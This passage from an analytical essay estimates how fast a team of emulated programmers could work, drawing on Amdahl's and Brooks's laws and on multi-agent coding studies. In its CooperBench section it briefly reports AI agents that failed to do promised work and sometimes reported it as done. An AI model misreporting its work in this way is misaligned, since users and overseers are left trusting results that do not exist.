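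A single 30-second test cycle would use up 8 hours and 20 minutes of a short-lived copy's ten-hour stint, so the operator would have to pause these copies during tests or give them work that needs no testing, such as reading and reviewing code.

Shulman gives another reason to end copies early. Copies made from one saved version start with the same motives and loyalties, which an operator can test thoroughly in advance. Different experiences may later change those motives and loyalties, but if the copies agree to deletion after a limited time, their values have no chance to drift apart. In a programming team, opinions about design would probably drift sooner than values. Two copies that had worked apart for six weeks might disagree about how to structure a program.

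### Programming in relay

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment with living programmers in which short stints went badly. They worked with the research organisation Ought, which wanted to know whether people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces that make sense on their own.

Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that call for a computer program. The first player on each problem saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and code for the next ten minutes. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer.

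The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total, and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours would have been enough to solve at least 32.

Goldhaber and Evans did not run a rigorous comparison, so they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players. In 15 of the 40 relays, no more than five people took part, so the problem got at most 50 minutes of work. Some of these relays might have succeeded if more people had joined.

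The longest relay's failure is harder to excuse, since 41 players spent nearly seven hours on it in total. A mistake in a single line of code probably caused it. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, because ten minutes was too short for any player to understand the program and find it.

One participant recalled that some problems came with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that in a few cases reading the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In some relays, players spent their turns cleaning up the notes instead of working on the solution. A reader of the post later proposed that every *n*th player only clean up the notes.

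Short-lived emulations would have a much easier time. A ten-hour stint is 60 times as long as a relay turn, so ten minutes of reading would take up less than 2% of it. The copies would also share habits and vocabulary, and all of them could know the codebase from the start. Still, the participant compared the relay to returning to one's own problem after a break, when people have to work out again what they did unless they left the right notes. A copy taking over from another copy of itself would be in much the same position.

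### Notes and the limits of AI coding agents

AI coding agents already work somewhat like short-lived copies. Each new session of an agent starts from the same trained model and usually has no information about earlier sessions except what is in its context. When a long job no longer fits in the context, the software typically replaces older text with a summary, or the agent keeps notes in a file for the next session to read.

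A context of a million tokens would hold about 208 hours of thought at one word per second, the rate used to convert tokens into hours. That is a fifth of what a thread in the reference case could have in one hour of real time. An agent can look up the exact wording of anything in its context, but it loses any detail that drops out unless a summary or a file preserves it. A programmer forgets the wording much sooner but keeps a sense of how the program fits together, which grows stronger each time they return to the code.

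Notes help people too, though they don't replace memory. DeLine and Parnin surveyed 371 programmers for *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010) and found that they rely heavily on notes to resume their work. Parnin and Rugaber review research that found written notes to be effective reminders, but people who use them recall less of the surrounding detail than people who make a mental note. An emulated programmer who writes notes for a successor might therefore list every task but leave out a detail that seemed too obvious to mention.

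Running several agents also strains the person who supervises them. In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), a developer reports being able to supervise at most about three or four agents in a typical session. The agents write code at the same time, but the developer has to judge their work one piece at a time and, at each switch, recall what the agent was doing and which earlier decisions still apply. The limit depends on the work, since two agents on unfamiliar design problems can be more tiring than four on routine changes. With clear instructions, the developer can supervise more agents because each can be left alone for longer.

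This is one person's experience. A team of emulations would avoid much of the strain because each copy could use its own judgement on its own job. But a copy that had to understand and approve the work of the other 99 would have the same limited attention as the original programmer, and running it faster would not let it keep more of their work in mind at once.

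## Steps that must happen in order

A hundred threads can do 100,000 thread-hours of work in an hour only if every thread always has something to do. Often some threads will have to wait, because one step depends on the result of another. For example, a programmer can't repair a fault until a test has found it, however many threads are available.

### How long a job takes

Let *W* be all the thinking a job needs, in subjective hours. The job's *longest chain* is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the most real time. Its length in real hours, *C*, is the thinking along the chain divided by the speed-up *s*, plus the machine time along the chain.

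Together, *n* threads do at most *ns* subjective hours of thinking in a real hour, so the job takes at least *W*/(*ns*). It also takes at least *C*, because the steps of the chain can't overlap.

Chen (2025), in *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops*, derives the same two limits for ordinary parallel programs and proves an upper limit as well. The proof also works for emulated programmers, provided that there are enough computers for every test to start at once and that any thread can take over any step. Suppose no thread sits idle while a step is ready for it. At each moment, either all the threads are thinking or at least one has nothing to do. The moments when all are thinking add up to at most *W*/(*ns*), since by then no thinking remains. When a thread has nothing to do, every step that could be under way is under way, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter at full speed.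 Those moments add up to at most *C*. The real time *T* therefore satisfies

max(*W*/(*ns*), *C*) ≤ *T* ≤ *W*/(*ns*) + *C*

The sum is at most twice the larger term, so an operator who just keeps everyone busy needs at most twice as long as the best possible schedule.

Suppose a job needs 20,000 subjective hours of thinking, and its longest chain of steps contains 200 of those hours and 40 test cycles. In the reference case, all the thinking takes at least 12 minutes. The chain takes 32 minutes, 12 for thinking and 20 for testing.

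| Arrangement | *W*/(*ns*) | *C* | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 12 min | 32 min | 32 to 44 min |
| Twice as many threads | 6 min | 32 min | 32 to 38 min |
| Twice the speed-up | 6 min | 26 min | 26 to 32 min |
| Test cycle of 15 seconds | 12 min | 22 min | 22 to 34 min |

Extra threads can't bring this job below 32 minutes. Extra speed can, but never below the 20 minutes of testing.

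Chen advises programmers to aim for ten times as much parallelism as they have processors, where parallelism means the total work divided by the longest chain. A job that needs all 100,000 thread-hours of the reference case would then have a longest chain of 6 minutes and would certainly finish within 66 minutes. But 6 minutes is only enough for six rounds in which a thread thinks for 8 hours and 20 minutes and then runs a test, and few large programs can be finished in six rounds.

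### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors because sequential steps would limit their speed. About 40% of the instructions in programs of the day managed data, and this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, a computer would then be only five to seven times as fast as one with a single processor.

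His paper has no equations, but others turned the argument into what they called Amdahl's law. If a share *f* of a job is sequential and *n* workers divide the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*n*)

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that is 80% parallel. Four processors make it 2.5 times as fast, and no number of processors can make it more than five times as fast. A programming job that is 10% sequential runs 9.2 times as fast with a hundred threads.

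Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results that seemed to contradict this. At Sandia National Laboratories, his team ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors and got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of each program was sequential, which under Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to about 110 to 200.

The explanation is that the team had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. People who get a faster computer rarely run the same simulation in less time. They use a finer grid or add detail, and mostly it is the parallel part of the work that grows. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed. If *f* is the sequential share of the time on the parallel machine, the speedup is

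*f* + (1 − *f*) × *n*

Suppose one emulated programmer designs a system for 6 minutes of the hour and a hundred threads then build it for 54. The sequential share of the hour is again 10%, but one thread would need 5,406 minutes for the same job, so the hundred are 90 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same result, because it uses the sequential share of the one-thread time, and the design takes only 0.1% of that.

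The same thing happens on a small scale with AI tools. In *15th September 2024*, Willison (2024) estimates that language models let him type code five to ten times as fast, and that typing code is about 10% of his work on software. By Amdahl's law, this saves him less than a tenth of his time, but he still finds that the speedup has a big effect on how ambitious his projects are.

Gustafson's formula suits a question about one hour of work better than Amdahl's does, because the time is fixed while the amount of work can grow. But the added work has to be able to run in parallel with the existing work. A hundred independent features would make a program larger without lengthening its longest chain of dependent steps. If each feature depends on the one before, the chain grows with the program and the extra threads are idle.

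### A fast mind with a slow machine

Amdahl's formula also applies to a single programmer who thinks faster. Machine time takes the place of the sequential share, and the speed-up takes the place of the number of workers. If a living programmer spends a share *m* of a job waiting for machines, the emulation finishes the job faster by a factor of

1 / (*m* + (1 − *m*)/*s*)

One of Cannell's readers estimated his own *m* at 10%, which keeps the gain below 10 at any speed. Someone in the same discussion who worked on cloud gaming put the share at 10% to 30%, and at 30% the gain can't exceed about 3.3. At 1%, a speed-up of 1,000 gives a gain of about 91, and a speed-up of a million gives just under 100.

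If a test cycle takes 30 seconds, at most 120 cycles can run in sequence in an hour, even if the programmer needs no time to think between them. A hundred threads, each with its own computer, could run 12,000 cycles in that hour, but no more than 120 in sequence. During each cycle, a waiting thread experiences 8.3 subjective hours at a speed-up of 1,000 and 347 subjective days at a speed-up of a million.

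A programmer's gain from speed therefore depends on how much thinking goes into each test. The table compares a living programmer with one thread of the reference case, assuming both just wait while each test runs.

| Thinking before each test | Living programmer, time per round | Emulated programmer, time per round | Rounds in an hour | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5.5 min | 30.3 s | 119 | 11 |
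| 1 hour | 60.5 min | 33.6 s | 107 | 108 |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 8 h 20.5 min | 60 s | 60 | 500 |
| 40 hours | 40 h 0.5 min | 174 s | 21 | 828 |

How much of the last 99% of the speed-up a programmer can use depends on how long they think between runs. It ranges from almost none for someone who runs the program after each changed line to most of it for someone who thinks for a week before each run.

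### How long real tools take

Thirty seconds is an assumption, and data on AI coding agents help to check it. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Qiu and colleagues studied 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions, in which agents alternate between running a language model and running tools. In SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), a University of Washington study of 433,000 tool calls by coding agents, 76% of the calls were shell commands, which include builds and tests.

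SyFI TraceLab also gives the length of the calls. The last column below converts it to subjective time at a speed-up of 1,000.

| Length of call | Share of calls | Share of total tool time | Subjective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 61.3% | 0.6% | Under 17 minutes |
| 1 to 10 seconds | 25.4% | 4.2% | 17 minutes to 2.8 hours |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | 10.0% | 11.7% | 2.8 to 17 hours |
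| Over 1 minute | 3.4% | 83.6% | Over 17 hours |

Some of this time is spent waiting for people. SyFI TraceLab reports that Claude, one of the agents in the data, spent about 664 hours waiting for users to answer its questions, compared with 1,247 hours on shell commands. It ran some 159,000 commands, which took 28 seconds each on average, close to the reference case. But SyFI TraceLab also reports a median of only a third of a second, since many commands do something trivial. An emulated programmer would therefore face many short waits and a few extremely long ones. At a speed-up of 1,000, even a third of a second would feel like five and a half minutes, so a thread that had to run a command every time it looked something up would find the work frustratingly slow.

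Individual projects vary just as much. Tratt's *The Fifth Kind of Optimisation* describes a test suite that takes 37 seconds when its tests run one after another and 2.5 seconds when they run in parallel on a 72-core server. Sawicki's *Iteration time is everything* describes a much slower set-up, in which a server builds the program and sends it to a separate device that has to restart. Each round takes 15 to 20 minutes, so only three or four fit into an hour. For a thread in the reference case, each round would last 250 to 333 subjective hours.

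Old and very large programs may be worse still. Brandur's *029 path of madness* quotes a programmer at Oracle who said that a single small feature takes six months to a year, and sometimes two years. If builds and tests that had to run one after another took up just 1% of a 2,000-hour working year, they would take 20 hours of real time, so speeding up the programmer could not fit that feature into an hour.

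### Cannell's case against programming

Cannell concluded that a mind running a million times faster than a person should do something other than program. A gigahertz workstation would seem to it like a kilohertz one, and compiling even a simple C++ program would take a subjective year. Complicated software needs many rounds of compiling and debugging, so it could take subjective centuries. Writing a book needs almost no computing, so the same mind, at a book per subjective year, could finish one every thirty seconds.

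Several people disputed the argument's assumption that the programmer's tools would stay as slow as they are. A reader of Hanson's blog who knew compiler design said that compilers for most languages don't have to work sequentially. Cannell himself thought the best strategy would be to build a massively parallel compiler. The reader who had proposed switching between a hundred projects agreed, and pointed out that even 100,000 subjective years of work on the compiler would take only about a month of real time.

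Some evidence suggests that large improvements are possible. Gwern has collected examples of software that careful design made ten or more times faster. But for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, the same collection cites an improvement of only about 2.5-fold since 2000, from better hardware and software together. Making tools faster has also become easier. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, danluu writes that technical work such as writing a special compiler to speed up text searches used to take considerable time and expertise, and is now trivial.

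Money shouldn't be an obstacle either. Hanson's *Em Software Engineering Bleg* (2014) assumes that the cost of renting emulations relative to other computers will stay about the same, and that the cost advantage of parallel software will keep growing. If a thread already needs a thousand Nvidia H100 chips to think, running its tests on a 72-core server would add little to the cost.

But adding parallel hardware eventually stops helping. Tratt's 72 cores made his tests about 15 times as fast. If sequential work alone explains why the speedup wasn't 72 times, it makes up about 5% of the work, and the tests would still take 2 seconds on unlimited cores. Physics limits how fast the sequential part can run. In *How fast can a serial computer be?*, Demmel imagines a computer that takes a trillion steps a second and fetches one piece of data from memory at each step. Light travels 0.3 millimetres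 during one step, so the memory can't be further away than that. To fit a terabyte into a square of that size, each word of data would have to occupy the area of a small atom. Such a machine is impossible, and even it would be only some hundreds of times faster than a processor that ticks a few billion times a second.

Within a single hour, the threads also need time to improve the tools. If they spend *x* minutes making the test cycle *k* times shorter, they come out ahead only if

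*x* < 60 × (1 − 1/*k*)

A project that halves the cycle time is worthwhile if it takes less than 30 minutes of the hour. If it takes 10 minutes, the remaining 50 minutes can fit 200 cycles instead of 100. An operator who knows in advance what the job will be should do this project before the hour starts.

Cannell's choice of C++ also makes the delay look longer than it needs to be. One reader called it the slowest mainstream language to compile and suggested that a fast mind would choose another, even if that meant writing more code. Cannell answered that C++ programs run fast, which matters a lot to someone whose computer seems to run at a kilohertz. Who is right depends on the program. Suppose a C++ program takes 25 seconds to build and 5 to test, while another language builds in 1 second but runs ten times slower. The C++ cycle takes 30 seconds and the other takes 51. If the C++ tests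 take only 1 second, the cycles take 26 and 11 seconds, so the other language is faster.

François-René Rideau, whose suggestions Hanson quoted in 2014, expected fast emulations to want very terse, abstract languages that also run efficiently on parallel hardware. These would be closer to APL, in which a few symbols can process a whole table of numbers, than to the wordier Java. He expected every check that could run while the program was being written or run to do so, because a bug that wastes a programmer's time would cost far more than it does now. He also argued that anyone who can afford to emulate a brain can treat memory and parallel computing as practically free.

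Every change would involve a year-long wait only if every change required a test of the whole program. One of Cannell's readers proposed dividing the program into components with precisely specified boundaries and writing independent tests for each. A fast mind could design the boundaries and write the tests quickly, because both take only thought, and the tests can all run at once. People do seem to work this way when code takes less time to write. The newsletter Computer Things describes using language models to write small tools that would otherwise take too long, and suggests that faster typing would make it easier to adopt practices such as writing tests before the code.

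Running tests side by side can replace some waiting. If a test can only pass or fail, a thread can write the next version of the program for each result and test both versions together with the first. To get through six such steps in one cycle, it needs 63 versions and 63 computers. If each version takes 10 subjective minutes to write, the six steps take 68 real seconds instead of about three minutes. But if each takes a subjective hour, writing all 63 takes longer than doing the steps one at a time, unless other threads help. The number of versions doubles with each further step, and many tests produce an error message that nobody could have prepared for.

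Cannell's argument also depends on how often a programmer has to run the program. When programs were on punched cards, many programmers waited a day for each result. Microsoft's *One Compile A Day* describes the patience, attention to detail and planning this required, and one commenter remembered that everyone spent more time checking. A thread in the reference case would be in a similar position, since its test cycle lasts about a working day. Rideau made the same comparison. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, fast compilers and interactive debugging can tempt people to take shortcuts and learn less, so having to wait might help.

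Checking before each run is probably the best of the replies, because it needs no new tools. An hour of checking takes a thread 3.6 real seconds. If that prevents even one failed run in eight, it saves more time than it takes.

But thinking can't replace every run. Suppose a programmer sped up 1,000 times traces a program by hand at one operation per subjective second. Tracing what a gigahertz processor does in 30 seconds would take 347 days of real time. The programmer can avoid a run by understanding in general what the code does, but can't trace each step as fast as the machine executes it. Some facts, such as how an undocumented library behaves, can be learned only by running the code.

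The claim that a fast mind has better things to do than program is strongest at the speed-up Cannell chose, one million. If programming is 1% machine time and writing needs none, that speed-up makes a programmer 100 times as productive and a writer a million times, so the writer gains 10,000 times as much. At a speed-up of 1,000, the factors are 91 and 1,000, and the writer gains only 11 times as much. One reader asked whether people fifty years earlier, with far slower computers, should have become writers instead of programmers. Cannell replied that someone who thought a million times faster than everybody else certainly should have. In Hanson's world, however, emulations do almost all the work and most of them are fast, so someone has to write the software, and a 91-fold gain is still large.

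### The delay that remains

The programmer has to wait for a step to finish if the next step depends on its result, nobody can work out that result in advance, and more hardware won't speed it up. Some tests require this kind of wait because they involve something outside the computer, such as a device that takes a minute to restart. Others check that a program still works after running for ten minutes, or simulate a process in which each moment depends on the last.

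The limit of 120 tests in sequence therefore applies only to the reference case. Tratt's parallel tests take 2.5 seconds, so up to 1,440 cycles would fit in the hour. A thread would wait 42 subjective minutes for each cycle at a speed-up of 1,000, and 29 days at a speed-up of a million. Cannell's objection still largely holds at the speed he had in mind, even after a fifteenfold improvement in the tools, but a thread at a speed-up of 1,000 could tolerate the delay.

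Task switching and pausing keep hardware busy during the remaining waits, but they don't make any single result arrive sooner. If a fault appears only after a program has run for 20 minutes, the team can watch it happen at most three times in the hour. If the team needs the third run to explain the fault, no time is left to test a repair.

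## Dividing, discussing and merging the work

Some jobs go slowly with a hundred threads even though few of their steps must happen in order. Somebody has to divide the job, each thread has to find out what the others have decided, and their changes have to work together in one program. This coordination takes time away from programming, and it usually takes more time as the team grows.

### Brooks's law

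Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s and later wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* about the experience. He is best known for the remark that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers call Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who were busy doing the work, and the team has to divide the job again. Everyone also has more colleagues to keep up with. If each of *n* people talks to each of the others, the number of links between them is

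*n*(*n* − 1)/2

Ten people have 45 pairwise links, 50 have 1,225, and the reference case's 100 threads have 4,950. Going from 50 threads to 100 doubles the hours of thought but roughly quadruples the links.

Few teams need a link between every pair of members. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a central coordinator, the number of links grows in proportion to *n* rather than *n*², where *n* is the size of the team. A hundred threads would then have only 99 links, but the coordinator would be part of all of them. If each link takes 5 subjective hours over the course of a job, the coordinator spends 495 hours talking, about half of its subjective time in one real hour.

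Ten groups of ten, each with a leader, would have 450 links within the groups and 45 between the leaders. An ordinary member would have 9 colleagues to keep up with and a leader 18, which is manageable. But news from one group would have to be passed on three times to reach an ordinary member of another.

### When more threads produce less

A formula by the performance analyst Neil Gunther, the universal scalability law, shows how such costs can make a larger team less productive than a smaller one. If one thread produces one unit of work in a given time, *n* threads produce

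*n* / (1 + α(*n* − 1) + β*n*(*n* − 1))

α measures how much threads wait for things that only one of them can use at a time, such as the right to change a shared file. β measures the effort that each pair of threads spends keeping each other up to date. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, and output levels off as the number of threads grows. If β is above zero, output peaks and then falls.

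Nobody knows what α and β would be for emulated programmers. As an illustration, suppose α is 0.02, β is 0.0005, and the job would take one thread 10,000 subjective hours. Each thread then spends 5 hours on each of its colleagues. The table shows how one thread's hours divide up at a speed-up of 1,000.

| Threads | Hours of work per thread | Hours of waiting | Hours of keeping up with colleagues | Real time for the job | Output relative to one thread |
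|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 180 | 45 | 74 min | 8.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 190 | 95 | 47 min | 12.7 |
| 44 | 227 | 195 | 215 | 38 min | 15.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 495 | 48 min | 12.6 |

Output peaks near 44 threads, and a hundred threads take slightly longer than twenty. An operator with hardware for a hundred threads would do better to run 44 and use the rest of the hardware for another job. Or, if hardware cost is proportional to speed, the operator could run the 44 threads 2.3 times as fast and finish in 17 minutes.

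These results depend heavily on β. The best team size is about √((1 − α)/β). If threads needed only half an hour for each colleague instead of five hours, the best size would be 140 threads, and 100 threads would produce 29 times as much as one. Forecasters often avoid the problem by assuming that output is proportional to the number of workers raised to a fixed power, called the parallelization exponent. Under that assumption, a larger team never produces less.

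The formula doesn't include the speed-up because threads that think a thousand times faster also talk to each other a thousand times faster. A hundred threads therefore lose the same share of their time to discussion as a hundred people with the same habits would.

### Whether copies of one person escape the law

A single very fast mind would get around Brooks's law, as one of Cannell's readers argued in 2011. It could do a whole team's work by taking each part of a large program in turn, with no communication links to maintain and only the effort of switching between parts. A hundred copies would still have to coordinate with one another, because they become separate minds as soon as they split.

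The copies would still avoid much of what slows down a human team. Nobody has to train a new copy. Since the copies share the original's knowledge and taste in design, they have good reason to trust each other's judgement. If the original plans the job before the split, every copy remembers the plan and the reasons for it.

The closest experiment with AI agents suggests that these shared memories help a lot. In *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one agent plans a job and then splits into workers. Each worker starts with the planner's entire conversation in its context, so it doesn't have to rediscover what the planner already knew. Before each parallel stage, the planner also writes conventions for the workers, such as names, formats and the interfaces between parts.

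The system runs a group of tasks in parallel only if it expects that to save time:

longest task + relearning + fitting the results together < sum of all the tasks

Suppose a program has ten components that each take 40 subjective hours. One thread needs 400 hours, while ten threads need 40 hours plus the overhead. If the overhead is 60 hours, the job takes 100 hours, so ten threads are only four times as fast as one.

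On four tasks, SquidAgent produced 42.9 words of finished output a second. The rate fell to 30.9 when Lin and colleagues started the workers without the planner's conversation, and to 32.6 when they restored the conversation but removed the conventions. Workers with identical memories therefore still needed to agree on conventions in advance, because those memories covered only what the planner had already decided.

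Speed fell most, to 29.1 words a second, when every eligible group of tasks ran in parallel, whether or not this was worthwhile. In one job, a mathematics reference work, agents could write six chapters in parallel, but a single agent was faster at writing four appendices full of cross-references.

The experiment is limited evidence about programming. The team designed the test jobs itself, the four used for these comparisons consisted mostly of documents, and words per second measures only volume. The grader rated the work about as good as a single agent's, but the grader was also a language model.

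Emulated copies would start with far more in common than SquidAgent's workers, but they would work separately for much longer. After one real minute at a speed-up of 1,000, each copy has about two working days of experience that the others lack. A copy could probably guess quite well how another would handle a problem they both understood, but not that the other had found an undocumented limit in the database two days ago and changed the design because of it.

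Copies also share their blind spots. Suppose a programmer misses 20% of the faults in the code they review. If two different people each miss 20% of the faults in the same code, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. Now suppose half of the faults the programmer misses are of a kind they never notice. Two copies would miss 11% of the faults, and a hundred copies would still miss 10%. An operator could reduce this problem by emulating two or three different programmers, though they would sometimes misunderstand each other.

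### Talking, merging and waiting for people

Coordination takes up thought, machine time and the time of people outside the computer, and a higher speed-up affects each of these differently.

A one-hour meeting between threads lasts 3.6 seconds in real time. If all hundred threads attend, it uses 100 thread-hours, or 0.1% of the raw budget. A one-hour meeting every working day would still take up an eighth of each thread's eight-hour day, as it does in an office.

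Merging code is slower because it needs machine time. Programmers who work in parallel usually edit their own copies of the code and later merge their changes into the main version. A *merge conflict* occurs when two people have changed the same lines and the software can't combine the changes automatically. Changes can also merge cleanly and still break the program, for example if one programmer renames a function while another writes new code that uses the old name. A build or a test will usually reveal the problem, but the team has to wait for it to run.

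Many companies use a *merge queue*, which tests each change together with everything that went in before it and accepts it only if the tests pass. With a test cycle of 30 seconds, a queue that tests one change at a time can handle 120 changes in an hour, or 1.2 for each thread in the reference case. A typical change would therefore contain about five months of one programmer's work and would be very hard to combine with the others.

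More computers can speed up the queue. One computer tests the first change, another tests the first two together, a third tests the first three, and so on up to a hundred. If everything passes, all hundred changes go in after 30 seconds. If one fails, the changes behind it need new tests. With a failure rate of 5% and a queue that is always full, about 19 changes would go in per round, or nearly 2,300 an hour, and each thread could merge its work about once in a 44-hour week. Uber's merge queue, SubmitQueue, refines this idea by predicting which changes are likely to pass and testing the most probable combinations in parallel.

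However, the failure rate would probably rise with the number of threads. If any two changes made at the same time had a 1% chance of clashing, a change made alongside 9 others would have a 91% chance of avoiding a clash, but one made alongside 99 others would have only a 37% chance. Brooks's count of links applies here too, since any of the 4,950 pairs among 100 threads could clash even if the threads never communicate.

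*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested this way of working with AI agents. In its system, CAID, a manager agent works out how the parts of a program depend on each other and assigns the parts to engineer agents. Each engineer has its own copy of the code and runs tests before submitting a change. The manager merges the changes one by one, and if one conflicts with the main version, the engineer that wrote it must resolve the conflict.

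The agents had to write Python libraries from a skeleton and pass the libraries' tests. Results improved when the number of engineers rose from two to four and worsened when it rose to eight. With four engineers, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 59.1%, compared with 53.1% for a single agent. But they took 1,583 seconds instead of 693 and cost more than four times as much.

The team took longer partly because it did more work, taking 313 steps while the single agent took about 85. The manager and four engineers together completed steps about 1.6 times as fast as the single agent. Geng and Neubig attribute the disappointing speed to merging, which remained sequential and had to wait for tests. This problem would be worse for emulated programmers, because their thinking takes almost no real time compared with a test.

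Engineers scored higher when each had a separate copy of the code, even though the copies then had to be merged. When they shared one workspace and had only instructions to stay out of each other's way, the score fell to 56.1%. In a second set of tasks, where agents had to reimplement the methods of research papers, engineers scored 63.3% with separate copies but 55.5% in a shared workspace, which was less than the 57.2% of a single agent.

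Consulting people outside the computer takes the most time. A thread that waits one minute for a reply loses 16.7 subjective hours. If the whole team needs the answer before it can go on, it loses 1,667 thread-hours, more than three weeks' worth of daily one-hour meetings of everyone. A person who answers one question a minute can answer only 60 in the hour, which is fewer than one per thread. The team would do better to settle what the customer wants before the hour begins, and to make a sensible guess and write it down whenever a new question comes up.

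### Where to cut the job

How much the threads need to communicate depends on who divides the work and where they divide it. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how much it matters who divides the work, using teams of one to five agents. Each team had twenty small programming tasks, such as writing the functions of a mathematics library. In some versions nearly all the tasks were independent, and in others most depended on one another.

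When the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower than one agent working alone. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work, and started writing functions before the code those functions relied on existed. They also sent more messages and had more rounds in which they talked without finishing anything.

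Free choice did let agents take over tasks that a slow colleague hadn't started, and the typical gap between the slowest agent and the average fell from 2.6 seconds to 1.4. This might help an emulated team too, since nobody can predict which of a hundred tasks will turn out to be difficult.

The figure of 1.36 isn't a good estimate of what a team of emulations would gain, because it covers teams of different sizes and includes jobs that even a perfect team could hardly have sped up. The tasks were also so small that a few messages made a noticeable difference, whereas an hour spent choosing a week-long task would add little to the total time. But the gap between the two arrangements came from how the teams divided the work, since the models and the tasks were the same.

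Assigning tasks in advance doesn't help much if the work is divided in the wrong places. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to have agents write whole programs, including using a single agent, using one agent for each file, and using the built-in team mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a lead agent divides the work as it sees fit.

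The fourth was their own system, Co-Coder, which first lists what each file will define and which other files it will use. It tries to minimise the time of the longest chain plus a penalty for every dependency that crosses from one agent to another. Files that much of the program relies on get an agent of their own, so they don't wait behind unrelated work. The top-level files that connect the rest of the program all go to one agent, and the remaining files are divided among agents so that files that use each other heavily stay together. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are finished.

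All four used the same language model, GPT-5 mini. The smaller programs averaged 243 lines and the larger ones 2,371.

| Arrangement | Smaller programs: tests passed | Time | Cost | Larger programs: tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8% | 800 s | $0.25 | 20.1% | 2,756 s | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 806 s | $0.36 | 23.3% | 1,771 s | $1.65 |
| Claude Code team | 54.1% | 536 s | $0.23 | 16.3% | 680 s | $0.38 |
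| Co-Coder | 68.1% | 442 s | $0.18 | 34.1% | 1,315 s | $0.67 |

On the smaller programs, using one agent per file took as long as using a single agent and cost 44% more. Agents made conflicting assumptions about each other's files and had to rewrite code. Co-Coder was about twice as fast as a single agent on both sets of programs and passed more tests. Its lead in tests passed tended to be largest on programs with many dependencies between files.

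This lesson should carry over to emulated programmers, because the dependencies are in the program and don't change with who writes it. Yang and colleagues also note that when almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder puts them all in one group and a single agent writes the whole program. Their times leave out testing, so an emulated team that had to wait for tests would gain less from a good division than the table suggests.

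A well-divided job can also go badly if the manager prioritizes the wrong parts. Geng and Neubig describe two runs of CAID on minitorch, a library for training neural networks. In one run, the manager assigned an engineer to the file that computes derivatives, which many of the tests need, and the team passed 34.3% of the tests. In the other, the manager kept several engineers busy but never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent. An experienced human programmer would probably have spotted the important file, but even a good one can misjudge which parts of an unfamiliar codebase the rest will depend on.

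### Failures that come from the agents

Some of the trouble in these experiments comes more from language models than from teamwork. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasons most closely. In each of 652 tasks, two agents started from the same codebase, and each had to add a different feature. The researchers chose features that could work together but usually required changes to the same code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. Afterwards, the researchers merged the changes and ran the tests for both features.

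Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each additional agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this decline would have happened even if coordination had been no harder. At the two-agent teams' success rate per feature, all three features would work 57% of the time and all four 47%, and coordination problems may account for the rest of the decline.

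Agents that could message each other did not complete significantly more tasks than agents that couldn't, though messaging did reduce merge conflicts. They spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. When an agent's first message contained a plan, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

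Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failures and sorted them by cause. In 42%, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and sometimes reported the work as done. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a direct question that got no answer.

A competent human programmer seldom claims to have written code that doesn't exist or ignores a colleague's question when the whole job depends on the answer, so an emulated team should avoid most of these failures. Failures to take a colleague's plans into account would probably become rarer but not disappear, because people also forget what they heard in a meeting. The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may already cooperate better.

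The set-up also made cooperation unusually hard, because the agents had to trust each other's descriptions of code they couldn't see. Members of an emulated team could read each other's code, though this would take some subjective time. If each of a hundred threads wrote 50 lines a day and everybody read everything, each would have 4,950 lines of other people's code to read every day. Even at ten lines a minute, that would take more than eight hours. Members of an emulated team would therefore also have to work without having read all the code, and rely on agreements about how the parts fit together.

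### Review and release

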